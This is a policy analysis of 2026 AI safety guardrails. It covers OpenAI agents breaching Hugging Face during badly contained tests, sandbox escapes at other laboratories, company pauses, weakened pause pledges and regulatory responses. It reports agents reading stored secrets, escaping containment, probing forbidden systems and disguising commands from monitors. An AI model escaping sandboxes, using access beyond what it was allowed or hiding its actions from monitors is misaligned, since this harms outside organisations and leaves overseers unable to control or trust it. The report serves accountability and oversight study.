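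| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The tools raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's systems, but staff treated each one as a problem with a test or a server. The incident managers did not learn how important the message board was, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

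Delay did harm even on the last day. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

Hugging Face noticed the attack without help from OpenAI. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected the intrusion and worked out what had happened largely with its own AI. It found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible five days after Hugging Face's announcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to connect it with its own agents, which would be far too long in a crisis between two governments.

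Safety filters also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the filters blocked the requests because the work involved malicious code. Hugging Face then used GLM, a model family from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)). The filters worked as intended, and the attack came from models running without them. OpenAI's plan to give more defenders access to its strongest cyber tools should help, provided that victims don't have to apply for access during an attack.

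### What changed, and who checked

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since required risky code to run in virtual machines (separate simulated computers) behind two independent layers of network controls. It is adding tripwires and building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind at once. A new procedure will specify in advance who may pause work when a model misbehaves. This procedure most directly addresses the failure of 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping the tests.

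OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after its staff had used what they learned from the breach to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. Detectors usually do better on cases their designers have studied than on new ones.

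Outsiders checked only part of the account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and it admits it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

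These terms excluded the questions most useful for judging the guardrail. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work, and it hardly looked at the earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and assess the developer's remedies, which could take months. The public still has only OpenAI's account of most of the failures in the table.

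METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the records its monitors ultimately read. Somebody independent should confirm that claim, because an embedded evaluator or a treaty inspector would depend on similar records.

### Escapes at other laboratories

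Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Google and Meta models also escaped test environments that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no products, had similar trouble in its own tests.

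So many similar failures suggest a shared cause. To measure dangerous abilities, companies switch off a model's safeguards and depend on a sandbox to contain it, even though they are testing the model because it may be good at breaking out. The failures also show the harm in having no common reporting system. If Anthropic had discovered and reported a break-in in the spring, OpenAI might have inspected its own sandboxes before July. But it is unclear when Anthropic first learned of one.

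### When companies held back

Companies also slowed down several times in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | All training and use of the research model behind the attack | The attack | No end date |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | The attack | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Safety and security work after the break-ins | Several weeks |
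| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Agents that got past its controls | Until it has better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No new date |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse that fell short of its standard | Until they improve |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next frontier model | A stricter standard | At least six weeks |

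Four of the seven decisions followed an incident that caused damage or nearly did, and test results prompted two others. The seventh, Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, came after neither, and Mathur reports that Amodei denied that any incident prompted it.

OpenAI's September pause is hard to judge because press reports disagree about its cause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past the company's internet controls on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If the chatbot incident was the cause, OpenAI's containment failed again about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but this time its staff stopped the run and the company then began the broader pause.

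Anthropic announced its two November decisions, to pause releases and to delay training its next model, on the same day, and some coverage confused them. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the pause in releases. CyberScoop gives the length of that pause as six weeks, but Mathur makes clear that the six weeks apply to the first stage of training the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. The company also limited its own staff's use of one finished model while it strengthened monitoring.

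A delay shows more about a company's priorities if the company gives up more by delaying. Amodei put the gap between the leading American companies at a few months. If that means three, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of a leader's advantage over its nearest rival. Chinese developers are generally six to twelve months behind, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them. Investors didn't seem to mind: *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Shareholders may have thought that the delay would cost the company little, or that a safer company would be worth more.

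Nobody outside the companies ordered these pauses or can stop a company from ending one early. The pauses show that a developer can stop and sometimes will. To credit a guardrail for a pause, an observer would also have to know that the company would have carried on without the guardrail.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In its first scaling policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed this promise for times when Anthropic lacks a significant lead. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

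The case for dropping the pledge is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic could add that, nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed a model voluntarily. But a pledge matters most when a company would rather break it. In November Anthropic chose when to delay, at a cost it considered acceptable, and could reverse the decision at any time. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no finding that would convince him of this. CyberScoop also read his essay as a warning that Anthropic won't stand still while competitors overtake it.

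The change will matter most when Anthropic's own evaluations go badly while a rival is level or ahead. Under the 2023 text, outsiders would have known that carrying on was a breach, whereas the new text could allow it. The change is a clear loss for anyone trying to check compliance, however responsibly Anthropic behaves.

### What governments have done

The strongest government action against a frontier model in 2026 came from the United States, which has no federal law on frontier safety. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the Commerce Department's licensing order of 12 June, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable to the public for 18 days. This shows that a government can quickly stop a model run by one of its own companies. It is unknown whether the shutdown made anyone safer, because by Anthropic's account the department never specified what was wrong.

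The EU's powers are broader and rest on published rules. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins and whether they had affected European organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

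Four months without a penalty doesn't mean that the AI Act has failed, because regulators need time to establish facts, and OpenAI's own investigation took more than a month. The bigger doubt is whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research, and the model that did most of the hacking was a research model. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. Its case might be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI also offers to customers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already contest the Act's reach. If the companies won that argument, the Act, Europe's most developed guardrail, would not apply to the stage of development at which most of the 2026 accidents happened.

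A much narrower European rule took effect on 2 December. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. App stores are an obvious place to enforce such a ban because there are few of them and many apps. It is too early to say whether fewer such images are circulating.

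An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC seems not to have announced any result by early December. The agency can punish deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a published safety promise might be deceiving its customers. If so, voluntary frameworks would have some legal force, but companies would also have a reason to promise less.

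Criminal law is a poor substitute because laws against hacking mostly punish people who mean to break in. When an agent breaks in during a badly contained test, there may be no such person to prosecute. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Which cases count for what

Half of the main cases fit either reading, so the table also gives the evidence that would change or settle each verdict.

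| Case | Verdict | Reason | What would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Working, as far as obedience goes | Anthropic promised access in September, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture had it by the end of November | A critical report that Anthropic suppressed or ignored |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Working | Internal tests changed a decision before the public could use the model | Proof that OpenAI would have withheld it for commercial reasons anyway |
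| Hugging Face attack | Failing | Containment broke repeatedly, and staff let the tests go on after a warning | Nothing likely, though later tests could show that the repairs work |
| Weakened pause pledges | Failing | Companies relaxed the rule as their models became more dangerous | A binding law that replaced the pledges |
| Low scores for frameworks | Failing | The documents fall short even before anyone asks whether companies follow them | Evidence that companies do much more than they write down |
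| White House commitment scores | Fits both | A missing document can mean a broken promise or a private one | Confidential audits of the same 16 companies |
| OpenAI's September pause | Fits both | Agents got past the controls, but the company stopped the work | The time from escape to detection, compared with July |
| Anthropic's November delay | Fits both | Real restraint, but no rule required it | A delay while a rival was ahead |
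| Commerce Department's June order | Fits both | The company obeyed, but had no stated fault to fix | Publication of the security concern |
| European inquiries | Fits both | The Commission has begun asking questions, but has not tested its powers | A decision on whether the law covers internal research |

Counting the embedded evaluators as a success is generous, since nobody outside Anthropic yet knows whether they have changed anything.

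None of these cases shows whether AI did less harm than it would have done without guardrails. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so the number of known cases rose from zero. But companies were also running more capable agents and disclosing more of what went wrong. The monthly number of attempted escapes per million agent tasks would be a useful figure. OpenAI may be able to calculate it, since its staff have searched millions of past runs for such behaviour. Its report charts how often agents probed forbidden systems during part of one training run, and the rate rose as training went on. The same figure for every month before and after July would show whether the repairs have worked.
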